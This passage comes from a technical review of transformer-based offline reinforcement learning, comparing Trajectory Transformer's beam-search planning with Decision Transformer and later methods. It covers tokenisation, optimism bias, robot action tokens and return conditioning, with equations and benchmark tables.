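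If the search selects the most probable sequence, it produces a trajectory that looks like the recordings. The program executes the first action, observes the actual next state and searches again. This is a form of imitation that fits a whole stretch of future behaviour, while behavioural cloning fits one action at a time. If the predicted sequence is only one action long, the method is the same as behavioural cloning.

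The same model can also aim for a particular final state. A causal transformer cannot use tokens that come later in the sequence, so Janner and colleagues moved the goal state to the front, giving the order $s_T, s_1, s_2, \dots, s_{T-1}$. Every later prediction can then depend on the goal:

$$P_\theta(s_t^i \mid s_t^{<i}, \tau_{<t}, s_T)$$

The recorded data need no goal labels, because each trajectory reached its own last state, which can serve as its goal. Return-conditioned supervised learning similarly uses the return a trajectory achieved as the target return.

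Neither version improves on the behaviour policy, and for offline reinforcement learning the search has to take reward into account. Ranking partial sequences by reward after every token would make no sense, because a reward appears only once per step. The search therefore works at two levels. It uses the model's probabilities to generate complete transitions, each with a state, an action, a reward and a return-to-go. It then treats these transitions as the vocabulary and keeps the sequences with the highest score. For a plan of $H$ transitions, the score is

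$$\sum_{k=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{k-1}\, \hat r_k + \gamma^{H-1} \hat R_H$$

The sum covers the predicted rewards along the plan, and the final term estimates the return from the last transition onwards. Without that term, the planner would ignore later rewards. For example, with $H = 2$ and no discounting, suppose one plan earns 5 at once and ends with a predicted return-to-go of 6, while another earns 3 and ends with 10. The first plan has the higher immediate reward, but the second has the higher total, 13 against 11.

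For the locomotion tasks, the beam search used a beam width of 256, a planning horizon of 15 transitions, and the last five transitions as context. It took the single most likely value for each feature of the next state but explored alternatives among the actions.

### A return the model predicts

Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer both include returns-to-go in the sequence. In Decision Transformer, the user sets a target return-to-go. Trajectory Transformer instead estimates the return-to-go of each imagined transition, and its search uses these estimates to compare plans. Because the user sets no target, they cannot request a return that the data do not support.

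In training, the label at each step is the return that the behaviour policy went on to earn, so the model learns to estimate the value of continuing as the behaviour policy would. A planner that beats the behaviour policy will usually do better than this estimate. Janner and colleagues accept the mismatch because the labels come directly from the data, which avoids the bootstrapped targets that cause trouble in Q-learning, and because the search uses the estimates only as a guide.

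How much the guide matters depends on the task. If every step of a long episode earned the same reward and $\gamma$ were 0.99, only about 14% of the discounted total would fall within 15 steps, and the return-to-go would have to account for the remaining 86%. Relying on it this much does little harm in locomotion, because a stride that is good for 15 steps is usually a good start for the steps after that. In a maze with one reward at the end, the behaviour policy's value may be little help in choosing which way to turn. For AntMaze, Janner and colleagues replaced that value with a Q-function learned by dynamic programming.

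### Predicting 100 steps of a humanoid

Planning depends on accurate predictions. Older model-based methods usually predict one step at a time with a feedforward network, so a small error in one step becomes part of the input to the next. To test how much this affects a transformer, Janner and colleagues trained one on recordings of a single trained policy controlling a humanoid, a simulated human figure with many joints. They compared it with the model from PETS, a well-known planning method. The PETS model is an ensemble of feedforward networks that output a normal distribution for the next state.

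Janner et al. tuned the size of the ensemble and of its networks, but could not get accurate predictions for more than a few dozen steps, and the simulated body ended up in physically impossible positions. The transformer's 100-step trajectories looked the same as those of the real policy. For a numerical comparison, they sampled 1,000 trajectories from each model, all from the same starting point, and used these samples to estimate the probability each model gave to the states in held-out recordings. As the prediction horizon grew, the transformer's accuracy fell much more slowly than the ensemble's.

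Janner and colleagues tested whether the transformer outperformed the ensemble because it could use earlier time steps. They cut its context to a single time step, which made it *Markovian*, meaning that its predictions depended only on the current step. It did about as well as the full model. They concluded that much of the advantage came from the architecture and from predicting the bins of a state one feature at a time. When they hid each state feature with a probability of 50%, the longer context made a larger difference, as expected when earlier steps contain information that the current one lacks.

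Feature-by-feature prediction had already proved useful without a transformer. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) used an ordinary feedforward network to predict state features in sequence, each conditioned on the ones before it. The main advantage of this approach is that it does not assume the features are independent given the current state and action. For example, if a walker may land on either its left or its right foot, a model that assumes independence can sample a state in which both feet are down, or neither. A sequential model samples the left foot's state first, then samples the right foot's state conditioned on it.

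In Hopper, some of the Trajectory Transformer's attention heads concentrated on the immediately preceding transition, as a Markovian model would. Others linked each state feature to the same feature at several earlier steps, and predicted actions depended more on past actions than on past states. This dependence on past actions resembles the smoothing that some planning algorithms apply to their actions.

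The humanoid test is easier than planning in one respect. The model learned from one policy's data and predicted that same policy's trajectories, including its actions. Planning requires predicting what would happen if the agent acted better than the policy in the data, and accuracy on the first task does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

Still, the result encouraged others to use transformers as simulators. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Trajectory Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, noted that existing model-based methods simulated only one to five steps, because predicted rewards fell as the simulation continued. They trained separate transformers for states and rewards, added small random changes to the actions in good recorded segments, and simulated up to 50 steps. Adding the simulated trajectories to the training data raised Decision Transformer's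 score on every dataset, by as much as 17.2 points on Hopper medium-replay, and raised CQL's score by an average of 2.2 points.

### Locomotion: the bins decide the ranking

On the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 with quantile bins and 72.6 with uniform bins.

| Dataset | Uniform bins | Quantile bins | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 44.0 | 46.9 | 42.6 |
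| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 44.1 | 41.9 | 36.6 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 40.8 | 95.0 | 86.8 |
| Hopper medium | 67.4 | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 99.4 | 91.5 | 82.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 106.0 | 110.0 | 107.6 |
| Walker medium | 81.3 | 79.0 | 74.0 |
| Walker medium-replay | 79.4 | 82.6 | 66.6 |
| Walker medium-expert | 91.0 | 101.9 | 108.1 |
| Average | 72.6 | 78.9 | 74.7 |

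Almost all of the difference between the two versions comes from HalfCheetah medium-expert, where quantile bins scored 95.0 and uniform bins 40.8. On the other eight datasets, quantile bins averaged 76.9 and uniform bins 76.6. Janner and colleagues attribute the gap to the wide range of velocities in HalfCheetah medium-expert. The range makes the uniform bins too coarse for the model to reproduce the expert's precise movements, so the score falls to about the level of the medium policy.

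The choice of bins therefore moved the average by 6.3 points, more than the distance between most of the methods in the comparison. With quantile bins, Trajectory Transformer beat CQL's 77.6 on the same version of the data by 1.3 points, which is about one standard error of the average, given how much the scores varied over 15 test runs per dataset. With uniform bins, it would have finished behind both CQL and Decision Transformer. The results show that planning with a sequence model could match good value-based methods on these tasks without a Q-function or explicit pessimism.

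### Does joint modelling keep the planner near the data?

Planning with a learned model can go wrong in much the same way as Q-learning. If the planner may propose any sequence of actions, it will find those for which the model wrongly predicts a high reward. Janner and colleagues compare this to the search for adversarial examples, inputs constructed to fool a classifier. They argue that their method largely avoids the problem because the same model generates the states and the actions. A candidate action enters the beam only if the model assigns it a high probability in that state, so the planner seldom evaluates actions that the behaviour policy would not have taken.

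The argument seems right about where the protection comes from, but it is probably incomplete, because the beam search still ranks its 256 candidates by predicted reward, which favours candidates the model overrates. *Efficient Planning in a Compact Latent Action Space* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives some indirect evidence on both points. Its planner, TAP, follows most of Trajectory Transformer's design but searches over learned codes that each represent three steps of behaviour. TAP's score penalises plans whose probability falls below a threshold.

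When Jiang and colleagues drew the codes at random instead of from the learned distribution, the average locomotion score fell by 37.9%, even with the penalty in place. This supports drawing proposals from a model of the data. When they set the threshold so low that predicted return dominated the score, the average still fell by 30.2%, so sampling likely plans was not enough. A threshold so high that the penalty always applied made the planner imitate the data, and the average fell by 20.2%. TAP's codes differ from Trajectory Transformer's tokens, so these percentages may not apply to Trajectory Transformer.

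*Portfolio Beam Search* (Elbaz and Salzman, 2025) is a more direct test because it keeps Trajectory Transformer's published weights and changes only the search. Elbaz and Salzman argue that ordinary beam search ignores how uncertain the model's predictions are. The model gives a probability for each reward bin, so they can compute a variance as well as a mean. They take high variance as a sign that the plan has moved away from the training data, and they give more weight to variance at later steps.

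They then divide the search effort between plans as an investor divides money between assets. If $\mu$ contains the predicted returns and $\Sigma$ the covariances, which depend on each plan's uncertainty and on how much the plans overlap, the shares $w$ maximise

$$w^\top \mu - \delta\, w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

The constant $\delta$ sets how strongly to avoid risk. In their toy example, three plans have predicted returns of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, with standard deviations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Ordinary beam search ranks the first plan highest regardless of its uncertainty. With $\delta = 1$ and a small regularising term left out, the best division gives the first plan about 54% of the effort, the second 46% and the third nothing.

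This raised the average on the nine locomotion datasets from 78.9 to 82.4 and cut the average standard deviation from 12.7 to 4.4. Only HalfCheetah medium-expert got clearly worse, falling from 95.0 to 92.4. Elbaz and Salzman took the scores for the original search from the 2021 paper instead of running it again, so part of the gain could come from differences in evaluation. But the large drop in variance suggests that the original planner often followed plans for which its own model's predictions were uncertain.

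### Lucky transitions

Staying near the data does not help when the same action can have different results. Suppose an agent is driving behind another car, which will either speed up or brake hard with equal probability. Following closely earns 10 if the other car speeds up and −100 if it brakes, an average of −45. Hanging back always earns 6, so the agent should hang back. But a beam search that samples both outcomes will find sequences in which the agent follows closely and the other car speeds up, and will keep them because they have the highest predicted return. Every transition in such a plan is common in the data, but the plan fails when the other car brakes, which the agent cannot control.

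The theory behind the method has the same flaw. Janner and colleagues justify ranking by reward through *control as inference*, a framework that treats good behaviour as something to infer. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets it out by attaching to every step a variable $\mathcal{O}_t$, which is 1 if the step was optimal, with probability $e^{r_t}$. Conditioning on $\mathcal{O}_t = 1$ at all steps makes trajectories with a higher total reward exponentially more probable. If the environment is deterministic, this amounts to ordinary planning. If it is random, the value of an action becomes

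$$Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\left[ e^{V(s_{t+1})} \right]$$

where $V$ is the value of the next state. The exponential makes the best outcome count for far more than its probability warrants. Take a risky action that leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to one worth −10 otherwise, and a safe action that always leads to a state worth −5. The risky action is worth −9 on average, but the formula gives it about −2.3 and so prefers it to the safe one. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the cause as a bias in the inferred transitions: knowing that the episode went well makes good luck more probable in hindsight, and the agent plans as though it could count on that luck.

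SPLT Transformer, a 2022 method, addresses this *optimism bias* by training one transformer to model the agent's policy and another to model the environment's response. At test time, it generates several candidate behaviours, predicts several possible responses to each, and picks the behaviour whose worst predicted response gives the highest return. In the car example, the worst predicted return is −100 for following closely and 6 for hanging back, so the car hangs back. On simulated driving tasks, including one in which the vehicle ahead unpredictably brakes or speeds up, SPLT did better than both Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer.

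Planning for the worst case can be too cautious. It would choose an action that always earns 1 over one that earns 100 with 99% probability and 0 otherwise. Such caution may suit driving better than tasks where a bad outcome does little harm.

Choosing next states greedily, as in the locomotion settings, limits optimism bias because the search cannot choose among several sampled outcomes. But it also leaves out every outcome except the most likely one. If the car in front sped up 60% of the time, the plan would include only that case, and the −100 would be left out of the calculation. This problem could not show up in the locomotion benchmarks because their physics is deterministic.

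### Seconds per action

Trajectory Transformer generates its plans one token at a time and plans again after every action. Janner and colleagues reported that choosing an action can take several seconds, too slow for most real-time control. Jiang and colleagues timed it on a single graphics card with a horizon of 15 and a beam width of only 64. Each decision took 1.5 seconds on Hopper and 32 seconds on Adroit, a simulated robotic hand with 24 controllable joints. At the Hopper speed, an episode of 1,000 steps would take 25 minutes. TAP, which generates one code for every three steps, took less than 0.05 seconds per decision on all the tasks, fast enough for a robot that needs 20 decisions a second.

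Trajectory Transformer also scored worse on the larger tasks. Jiang and colleagues report that it averaged 6.1 on the eight Adroit datasets from human demonstrations and cloned policies, compared with 11.7 for behavioural cloning, 14.8 for IQL and 19.6 for TAP. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it scored below behavioural cloning on the medium and medium-replay datasets. Modelling every feature separately works well when there are few features, but robots with more features need longer sequences, and an error in any token carries over into the rest of the plan.

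Researchers still combine beam search with generative models of behaviour. *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) keeps a beam of action sequences and refines them with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into plausible data step by step. It adds noise to the future part of each candidate and then removes it, holding the earlier actions fixed, rather than extending the sequence by one token. The method learns from data it collects as it goes, and its plans over long horizons can be unreliable when its model of the environment is inaccurate.

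## Per-timestep and per-feature tokens compared

Trajectory Transformer is slow mainly because it gives every number in a trajectory its own token, whereas Decision Transformer encodes a whole state as one token. The longer sequence has benefits, but they are hard to measure because the two methods also differ in what they learn to predict and how they choose actions.

### Counting tokens in Hopper

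At three tokens per step, Decision Transformer's 20-step context contains 60 tokens, and it produces the next action in a single pass through the network. At 16 tokens per step, Trajectory Transformer's five-step context contains 80 tokens. To choose one action, it plans 15 steps ahead, generating 240 tokens for each of 256 beams, or 61,440 in total.

An attention layer computes a weight between each token and itself, and between each token and every earlier one, so a sequence of $n$ tokens needs $n(n+1)/2$ weights. Decision Transformer needs 1,830 weights for 20 steps of history (60 tokens), while Trajectory Transformer needs 3,240 for five steps (80 tokens). With 20 steps, Trajectory Transformer would have 320 tokens and need 51,360 weights, 28 times as many as Decision Transformer. Planning needs far more. Even if each new token depends on only the latest 80, one decision takes 240 × 80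 × 256, or about 4.9 million, weights per layer.

Jiang and colleagues give the computation needed for a plan with $T$ steps and $D$ tokens per step as $O(D^2T^2)$. The pen task for the Adroit hand takes 71 tokens per step and Hopper takes 16, so by this formula a plan should need $(71/16)^2$, or about 20, times as much computation for the pen task. The decision times they measured were 32 seconds for the pen task and 1.5 seconds for Hopper, a factor of 21. Decision Transformer would still use three tokens per step for the hand, with wider input and output layers.

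*Unified token representations for sequential decision models* (2025) merges the three tokens for each timestep into one, which cuts the number of attention weights for 20 steps almost ninefold. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) does the opposite for agents that learn a new task from the history in their context. It gives the observation, action and reward separate tokens, whereas earlier models of this kind packed a whole transition into one vector.

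### Two recorded actions and their average

The longer sequence helps most when the data contain several good actions for the same state. Suppose that in one state, half the recordings combine a hip torque of −1 with a knee torque of +1, and the other half do the reverse. Decision Transformer is trained with squared error and, as *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) notes, has a deterministic policy, so it learns to always output the average, which is zero torque at both joints.

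Predicting bins solves only part of the problem. If the model had a separate probability table for each joint, both tables would give one half to −1 and one half to +1. Sampling from them independently would produce (−1, −1) or (+1, +1) half the time, and neither is in the data. Trajectory Transformer instead predicts the second joint after it has chosen a value for the first:

$$P(a^1, a^2) = P(a^1)\,P(a^2 \mid a^1)$$

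After a hip torque of −1, the knee torque is +1 with probability 1. The loss per recorded action is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39, for the separate tables and ln 2 + 0, or about 0.69, for the chain.

Predicting features one at a time also keeps the output small. With 100 bins per feature, Hopper's three torques have a million possible combinations. A single table covering them all would need a million entries, whereas the chain makes three choices among 100 options. Janner and colleagues use the same 100-value output layer at every position in the sequence, because the order of the tokens already determines which feature comes next.

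Averaging the two actions does harm only where the model's inputs are the same for both groups of recordings. Decision Transformer also receives up to 20 steps of history and a return-to-go, which may be enough to separate the actions if they came from different policies or led to different returns. Coarse tokens do not require squared error either, since for Atari, Decision Transformer reads three tokens per step and predicts a probability for each discrete action. The benefit of per-feature tokens comes from how the model produces its output, so a model could in principle read compact tokens and still generate the features of an action one at a time.

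### Precision and outliers

If a torque ranges from −1 to 1, then 100 uniform bins are each 0.02 wide, and decoding a bin to its centre can be wrong by up to 0.01. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the precision of their predictions, and they work out the limit. The best possible model puts all its probability on the correct bin and spreads it evenly within that bin. For a feature that ranges from $\ell$ to $r$, with $V$ bins, its log-likelihood is

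$$\ln \frac{V}{r - \ell}$$

With 100 bins and a range of 2, this limit is ln 50, or about 3.91, and doubling the number of bins adds 0.69. An outlier of 99, as in the earlier example, stretches the range to 100 and lowers the limit to ln 1 = 0. Decision Transformer does not round its inputs or outputs, but an extreme recorded action still strongly affects a squared error.

### Separating the tokens from the loss and the planning

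The 2021 papers each combined a choice of tokens, a choice of loss (actions only, or everything) and a way of choosing actions (conditioning on a target return, or planning). Other combinations are possible, and Chen and colleagues tried one in a small experiment on finding the shortest path through a random graph of 20 nodes. They kept coarse tokens but trained the model to predict the return-to-go as well as the action. The return here is minus the number of steps $k$ to the goal, and walks lasted at most $T = 10$ steps. At test time, the program reweighted the model's own predictions in favour of short paths:

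$$P(k \mid \text{history}) \propto P_{\text{model}}(k \mid \text{history}) \times (T + 1 - k)^{10}$$

This multiplies the odds of a three-step path over a six-step path by $(8/5)^{10}$, or about 110. The model then conditions on a return it predicted itself, so it needs no target from the user and no search through possible futures.

Few comparisons on the standard benchmark change only one of these choices. In the table below, the TAP scores and the Trajectory Transformer score next to them are averages over twelve datasets, the usual nine plus three for the four-legged Ant.

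| Comparison | What differs | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer predicting actions only, or states and returns as well | Loss | No improvement; no figures given |
| Trajectory Transformer with uniform or quantile bins | Placement of the bins | 72.6 and 78.9 |
| TAP choosing the most probable plan, or weighing return too | What the planner aims for | 65.8 and 82.5 |
| TAP planning 3 or 15 steps ahead | Length of the plan | 71.9 and 82.5 |
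| Trajectory Transformer or TAP | Tokens, training loss and plan scoring | 82.2 and 82.5 |
| Decision Transformer or Trajectory Transformer | Tokens, loss and choice of actions | 74.7 and 78.9 |

The TAP experiments give the clearest evidence that planning for return matters, but the benefit varies widely between datasets. On Hopper medium-replay, TAP scored 87.3 when it planned for return and 3.0 when it chose the most probable plan. It scored 90.2 there when planning nine steps ahead and 29.4 with three, while on HalfCheetah medium-expert three steps did as well as 15. Almost half of the total gain from longer plans comes from Hopper medium-replay. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the gain is so large there because Hopper falls over easily, which ends the episode, and because the replay data mix many policies, which gives the planner more to choose from.

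Janner and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same Q-function. On five AntMaze datasets, IQL's usual policy extraction averaged 63.2, and Trajectory Transformer averaged 84.0 when it planned with IQL's Q-function. This suggests that planning can make better use of a value estimate, although the planner also uses its own model of the data.

Of the comparisons here, TAP against Trajectory Transformer comes closest to testing token size. TAP keeps the transformer and beam search, but it also differs by training on squared error and penalising improbable plans. Their overall averages are nearly equal, but Trajectory Transformer leads by 78.9 to 74.8 on the usual nine datasets, while TAP leads by 105.8 to 92.1 on Ant, which needs 37 per-feature tokens per step. Using per-feature tokens seems to become a disadvantage as robots get more complicated, which fits the results on the Adroit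 hand.

The 4.2-point gap between Decision Transformer and Trajectory Transformer cannot be attributed to tokens, loss or planning alone, because the models differ in all three, as well as in context length and in whether they predict continuous values or discrete bins. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of token size, which would require splitting Decision Transformer's tokens while keeping its loss and target return the same.

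### Learned codes for several steps

TAP keeps discrete tokens but makes the sequence much shorter. Its encoder, a transformer, takes each step's state, action, reward and return-to-go as a single token and pools its output vectors over every three steps. It then replaces each pooled vector with the nearest of 512 learned vectors, whose index is the code. This technique is called *vector quantisation*. A decoder turns the current state and a sequence of codes back into a trajectory, and another transformer learns which codes are likely to follow one another. A 15-step plan takes five codes, which gives $512^5$, or about 35 trillion, possible plans. For the same plan length in Hopper, Trajectory Transformer uses 45 action tokens, which gives $100^{45}$ possible action sequences.

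A small number of codes is enough because the decoder already has the current state, so the code only has to specify which of the recorded continuations comes next. If the data came from three fixed policies, three codes could be enough, however many joints the robot had. When Jiang and colleagues removed the state from the decoder's input, the scores fell drastically.

The compression also makes it hard to use TAP to predict what would happen after a particular sequence of torques, which an ordinary simulator can do directly. TAP also does not distinguish variation in the behaviour policy from variation in the environment. In the driving example, one code could stand for following closely while the other car speeds up, so a planner that selected it would be choosing the other car's behaviour along with its own car's.

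In *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) argues that sequence models predict accurately but are limited by the search algorithms used with them. To make planning faster and better, the thesis introduces Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates all the steps of a plan together, so that sampling from the model and planning with it become nearly the same operation.

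### Action tokens in robot models

Per-feature tokens have lasted longest for actions. Gato, which DeepMind trained on many different tasks in 2022, gives every state and action feature its own token, as Trajectory Transformer does. Vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands, adopted per-feature tokens only for actions. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) lists RT-2 and OpenVLA among the models that put each action coordinate into bins. Binning lets a model pretrained on text and images produce movements with the same next-token prediction it already uses for words.

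These robot models tokenise actions as Trajectory Transformer does, but like Decision Transformer they are trained with a loss on actions only. They use neither a target return nor a planner, so they are a form of behavioural cloning guided by instructions.

Binning works poorly when a robot needs many commands per second. In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) describe the usual scheme, which sorts each action feature at each time step into one of 256 uniform bins. For an arm with seven action features and 50 commands a second, one second of movement takes 350 tokens. To find out why models trained this way learn badly, they trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points and sampled the same curves at 25 to 800 points. The error was low at coarse sampling rates but rose steeply at finer ones, until the model just repeated its first value. With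 very short steps, each value is almost equal to the one before, so copying already achieves a low loss and the model has little left to learn from. The same should apply to Trajectory Transformer's state tokens, although its accurate 100-step predictions for the humanoid suggest that the problem did little harm at the simulator's rate.

FAST compresses the actions before the model learns to predict them. It first scales each feature so that its 1st and 99th percentiles in the data become −1 and 1, which keeps a few outliers from stretching the scale. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, also used in JPEG, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of cosine waves. For example, if a command rises through 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the weights of the four waves are 1.10, −0.22, 0 and −0.02. FAST multiplies them by 10 and rounds, giving 11, −2, 0 and 0. Decoding these gives 0.42, 0.50,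 0.60 and 0.68, so two non-zero numbers describe the movement to within 0.02.

Smooth movements produce many zeros. The last step, byte-pair encoding, compresses most of them by merging frequent combinations into single tokens, as it does in language models. The lowest frequencies of all the features come first in the sequence, so the model generates the overall shape of the movement before the details. Pertsch and colleagues found that this order made the robot's behaviour more stable. The robot model π0 with FAST matched a version that generates actions by diffusion and took up to five times less training.

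Pertsch and colleagues also found that learned codes broadly similar to TAP's failed on fast tasks that needed fine control. Later work has returned to learned codes. *FASTer* (2025) learns a codebook for actions and has the model generate tokens in blocks to save time. Lian and colleagues compress eight steps of movement into 16 learned tokens and argue that a small average error is not enough. If two demonstrations need a gripper at 0.500 and 0.510, and the tokeniser decodes these positions as 0.506 and 0.504, each error is only 0.006 but the order of the positions is reversed. Bins can also lose such differences, since two positions in the same bin become identical.

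Their tokeniser therefore has an extra training objective that rewards it for keeping similar movements closer together than dissimilar ones. They trained the same policy model with each tokeniser, which makes this a much cleaner test of tokens than any of the 2021 comparisons. Their method succeeded in 94.8% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and in 68.8% on a version with unfamiliar changes. The best alternatives were 1.1 and 4.5 points behind. However, the policy was trained to imitate demonstrations, so the result does not show which tokens are best for pursuing reward.

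Robot researchers have not settled on discrete tokens either. Lian and colleagues describe models that output continuous actions through diffusion, and others that use tokens in pretraining and a continuous output for control. One variant of OpenVLA is trained with absolute error. In the two-torque example, every prediction between −1 and +1 has the same expected absolute error, so this loss does not favour either recorded action over the values between them. Such models still work, which suggests that conflicting actions are less of a problem in their data than the example implies.

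### Predicting the future without generating it

Some recent models predict the future in a compressed form and use the prediction to choose an action. *DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, 2026) conditions on a predicted summary of the next $K$ steps instead of the return-to-go. The paper argues that a return gives little information about what should happen, since very different trajectories can earn the same one.

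One encoder compresses the recent history into a vector $H_t$, and a slowly updated copy of it compresses the actual next $K$ steps into a vector $F_t$. A predictor learns the distribution $q(F_t \mid H_t)$. The model samples a prediction $\hat F_t$ from this distribution, and small networks turn it into a scale $c_t$ and a shift $b_t$ for the transformer's internal vector $h_t$:

$$\tilde h_t = (1 + c_t) \odot \text{LayerNorm}(h_t) + b_t$$

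Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors element by element, and LayerNorm is a standard rescaling. The model predicts the action from $\tilde h_t$. The loss is the squared error of the actions plus the negative log-likelihood of $F_t$. The loss therefore covers the future, as Trajectory Transformer's does, but the model does not have to generate every feature of every state, and it does not search.

During pretraining, however, the prediction contains no information about the recorded action beyond what the history already provides. It is a random sample that depends only on the history $\tau$, so in the derivation by Ni and colleagues it drops out:

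$$P(a_t \mid \tau, \hat F_t) = \mu(a_t \mid \tau)$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy. The best that pretraining can achieve is therefore behavioural cloning, although learning to predict the future may still improve the network's internal representation. Decision Transformer's return-to-go is different because it comes from what actually followed the recorded action. In DT-JEPA, reward enters only during online fine-tuning, when two learned Q-functions evaluate the policy's actions and the program trains on the better of the newly collected trajectories.

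Ni and colleagues tested the parts of their method on four simulated robots with reward functions absent from pretraining. The full model averaged 87.3. It averaged 83.0 when the predicted future entered as an extra token instead of a scale and shift, and 80.4 without the Q-functions. A Decision Transformer that received its return-to-go through the same scale and shift averaged 68.8. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the conditioning signal, but it puts a return-conditioned model at a disadvantage, because a new reward function changes what a given return means. The 18.5-point gap between the Decision Transformer and the full model probably overstates the advantage of a predicted future on tasks where the reward stays the same.

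## Asking for more than the data contain

Return-conditioned models are attractive because a user can ask for a good return, but good returns are rare or absent in many offline datasets. When the requested return exceeds any in the dataset, the data no longer determine the right action, and the action the network outputs depends on its architecture and training.

### Zero over zero

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, wrote down the policy that this kind of training would reach with unlimited data and a perfect network. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\beta(g \mid s, a)$ the probability that a return-to-go of $g$ follows. By Bayes' rule, the ideal return-conditioned policy is

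$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

The fraction raises the probability of actions that lead to the requested return more often than average, and lowers the others. Suppose the behaviour policy goes left 90% of the time and right 10%, and that a return of 50 follows 2% of left moves and 40% of right moves. The denominator is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.058. Requesting a return of 50 therefore raises the probability of going right from 10% to 0.04/0.058, or 69%.

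Suppose the user asks for a return of 80, which never followed either action. The formula then gives zero over zero for both actions. The training loss doesn't determine the answer either, because it includes errors only on recorded pairs of state and return.

A network has to generalise even inside the data, since real-valued returns seldom repeat exactly. But a request for a return of 50 usually has recorded returns close to it on both sides, such as 49 and 51, whereas a request above the maximum has them only below it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the user therefore has to choose between a low target, which may produce mediocre behaviour, and a high one, which may take the model outside its data.

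### The optimism of 2021

Chen and colleagues varied Decision Transformer's target over a wide range on Atari games and on the medium-replay locomotion data. On Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker, the obtained return matched the target almost perfectly. On Seaquest, when the target exceeded the best return in the data, so did the obtained return, which they took as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. Their highest Atari targets were 2,500 in Qbert and 1,450 in Seaquest, each about five times the best recorded return.

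The Seaquest result is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems. If 1,450 is five times the maximum, the best recorded episode earned about 290. The same transformer trained without returns scored 969 on Seaquest, more than three times that maximum, and 2,464 on Qbert, where the best recorded episode earned about 500. A policy that only copies the data is unlikely to beat the best episode in it by so much, so the recorded returns and the test scores are probably on different scales. One possible reason is that Atari agents usually train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. If the scales do differ, a score above the recorded maximum is little evidence that the model extrapolated.

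*Online Decision Transformer* includes a cleaner test, with a model pretrained on Hopper's medium data and the achieved return averaged over 100 episodes for each target return. The achieved return rose with the target up to a point, then stayed level even for targets far outside the data.

This suggested a convenient rule that setting a very large target return would get the best performance the model could give. The rule has lasted, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) describes setting the first target above the highest theoretically possible return as the general practice. This is reasonably safe for models whose curve levels off, but not every return-conditioned model has such a curve.

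### Collapse in one network, a plateau in another

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared Decision Transformer with RvS, a feedforward network that Emmons and colleagues had shown to perform nearly as well. They trained both on the three Walker datasets and raised the target return well above the highest return in the data.

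With the medium and medium-expert data, neither model's return collapsed at high targets. With the medium-replay data, RvS's return rose with the target up to about the best recorded return and then collapsed, while Decision Transformer's stayed flat. Most trajectories in that dataset have low returns, so the network trains on few examples with high targets.

The collapse matters when the user cannot tune the target return. Emmons and colleagues chose a target for each task, but Nguyen and colleagues used the expert's return for every task. RvS then scored 16.2 on HalfCheetah medium and −0.4 on HalfCheetah medium-replay, the latter no better than random actions. Decision Transformer scored 42.5 and 34.5, respectively.

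Nguyen and colleagues suspected that attention caused the difference. Decision Transformer receives the state and the return-to-go as separate tokens, so its attention layers can put almost no weight on the return and still predict the recorded actions well. A feedforward network mixes the two inputs in its first layer, so it cannot ignore either one as easily.

To test this, they built DT-Concat, which joins the state and the return-to-go into a single token at each time step and is otherwise a Decision Transformer. The return it achieved depended strongly on the target and dropped quickly once the target went outside the range in the data. This supports their explanation, but merging the tokens may also hurt performance in another way, because a very large target can swamp the state when the two share one vector.

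The original model's input layer may contribute to the plateau too. Chen and colleagues normalised each token's vector after the linear layer, which fixes its size. As the target grows, the normalised vector approaches a constant, so two very large targets give the rest of the network nearly the same input. In the Atari models, a function that squeezes every number between −1 and 1 has a similar effect.

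Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured the attention weights in a Decision Transformer they trained on the medium-replay data for Ant, a four-legged robot. In the first attention layer, most of the attention from the state token used to predict the action went to state tokens, and very little went to returns-to-go.

### A plateau does not mean that the model follows the target

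If targets of 3,600 and 7,200 both produce a return of 2,000, the model is robust, but the target no longer affects the return. Robustness may be enough for a user who only wants the highest return, but the model fails a user who wants a game opponent of medium strength or a robot that walks at half speed.

Tanaka and colleagues tracked the running target through whole episodes on Ant. Ideally, it reaches zero at the last step. With Decision Transformer, it fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero for every initial target they tried, because the robot kept collecting reward at the same pace after it had earned the requested amount.

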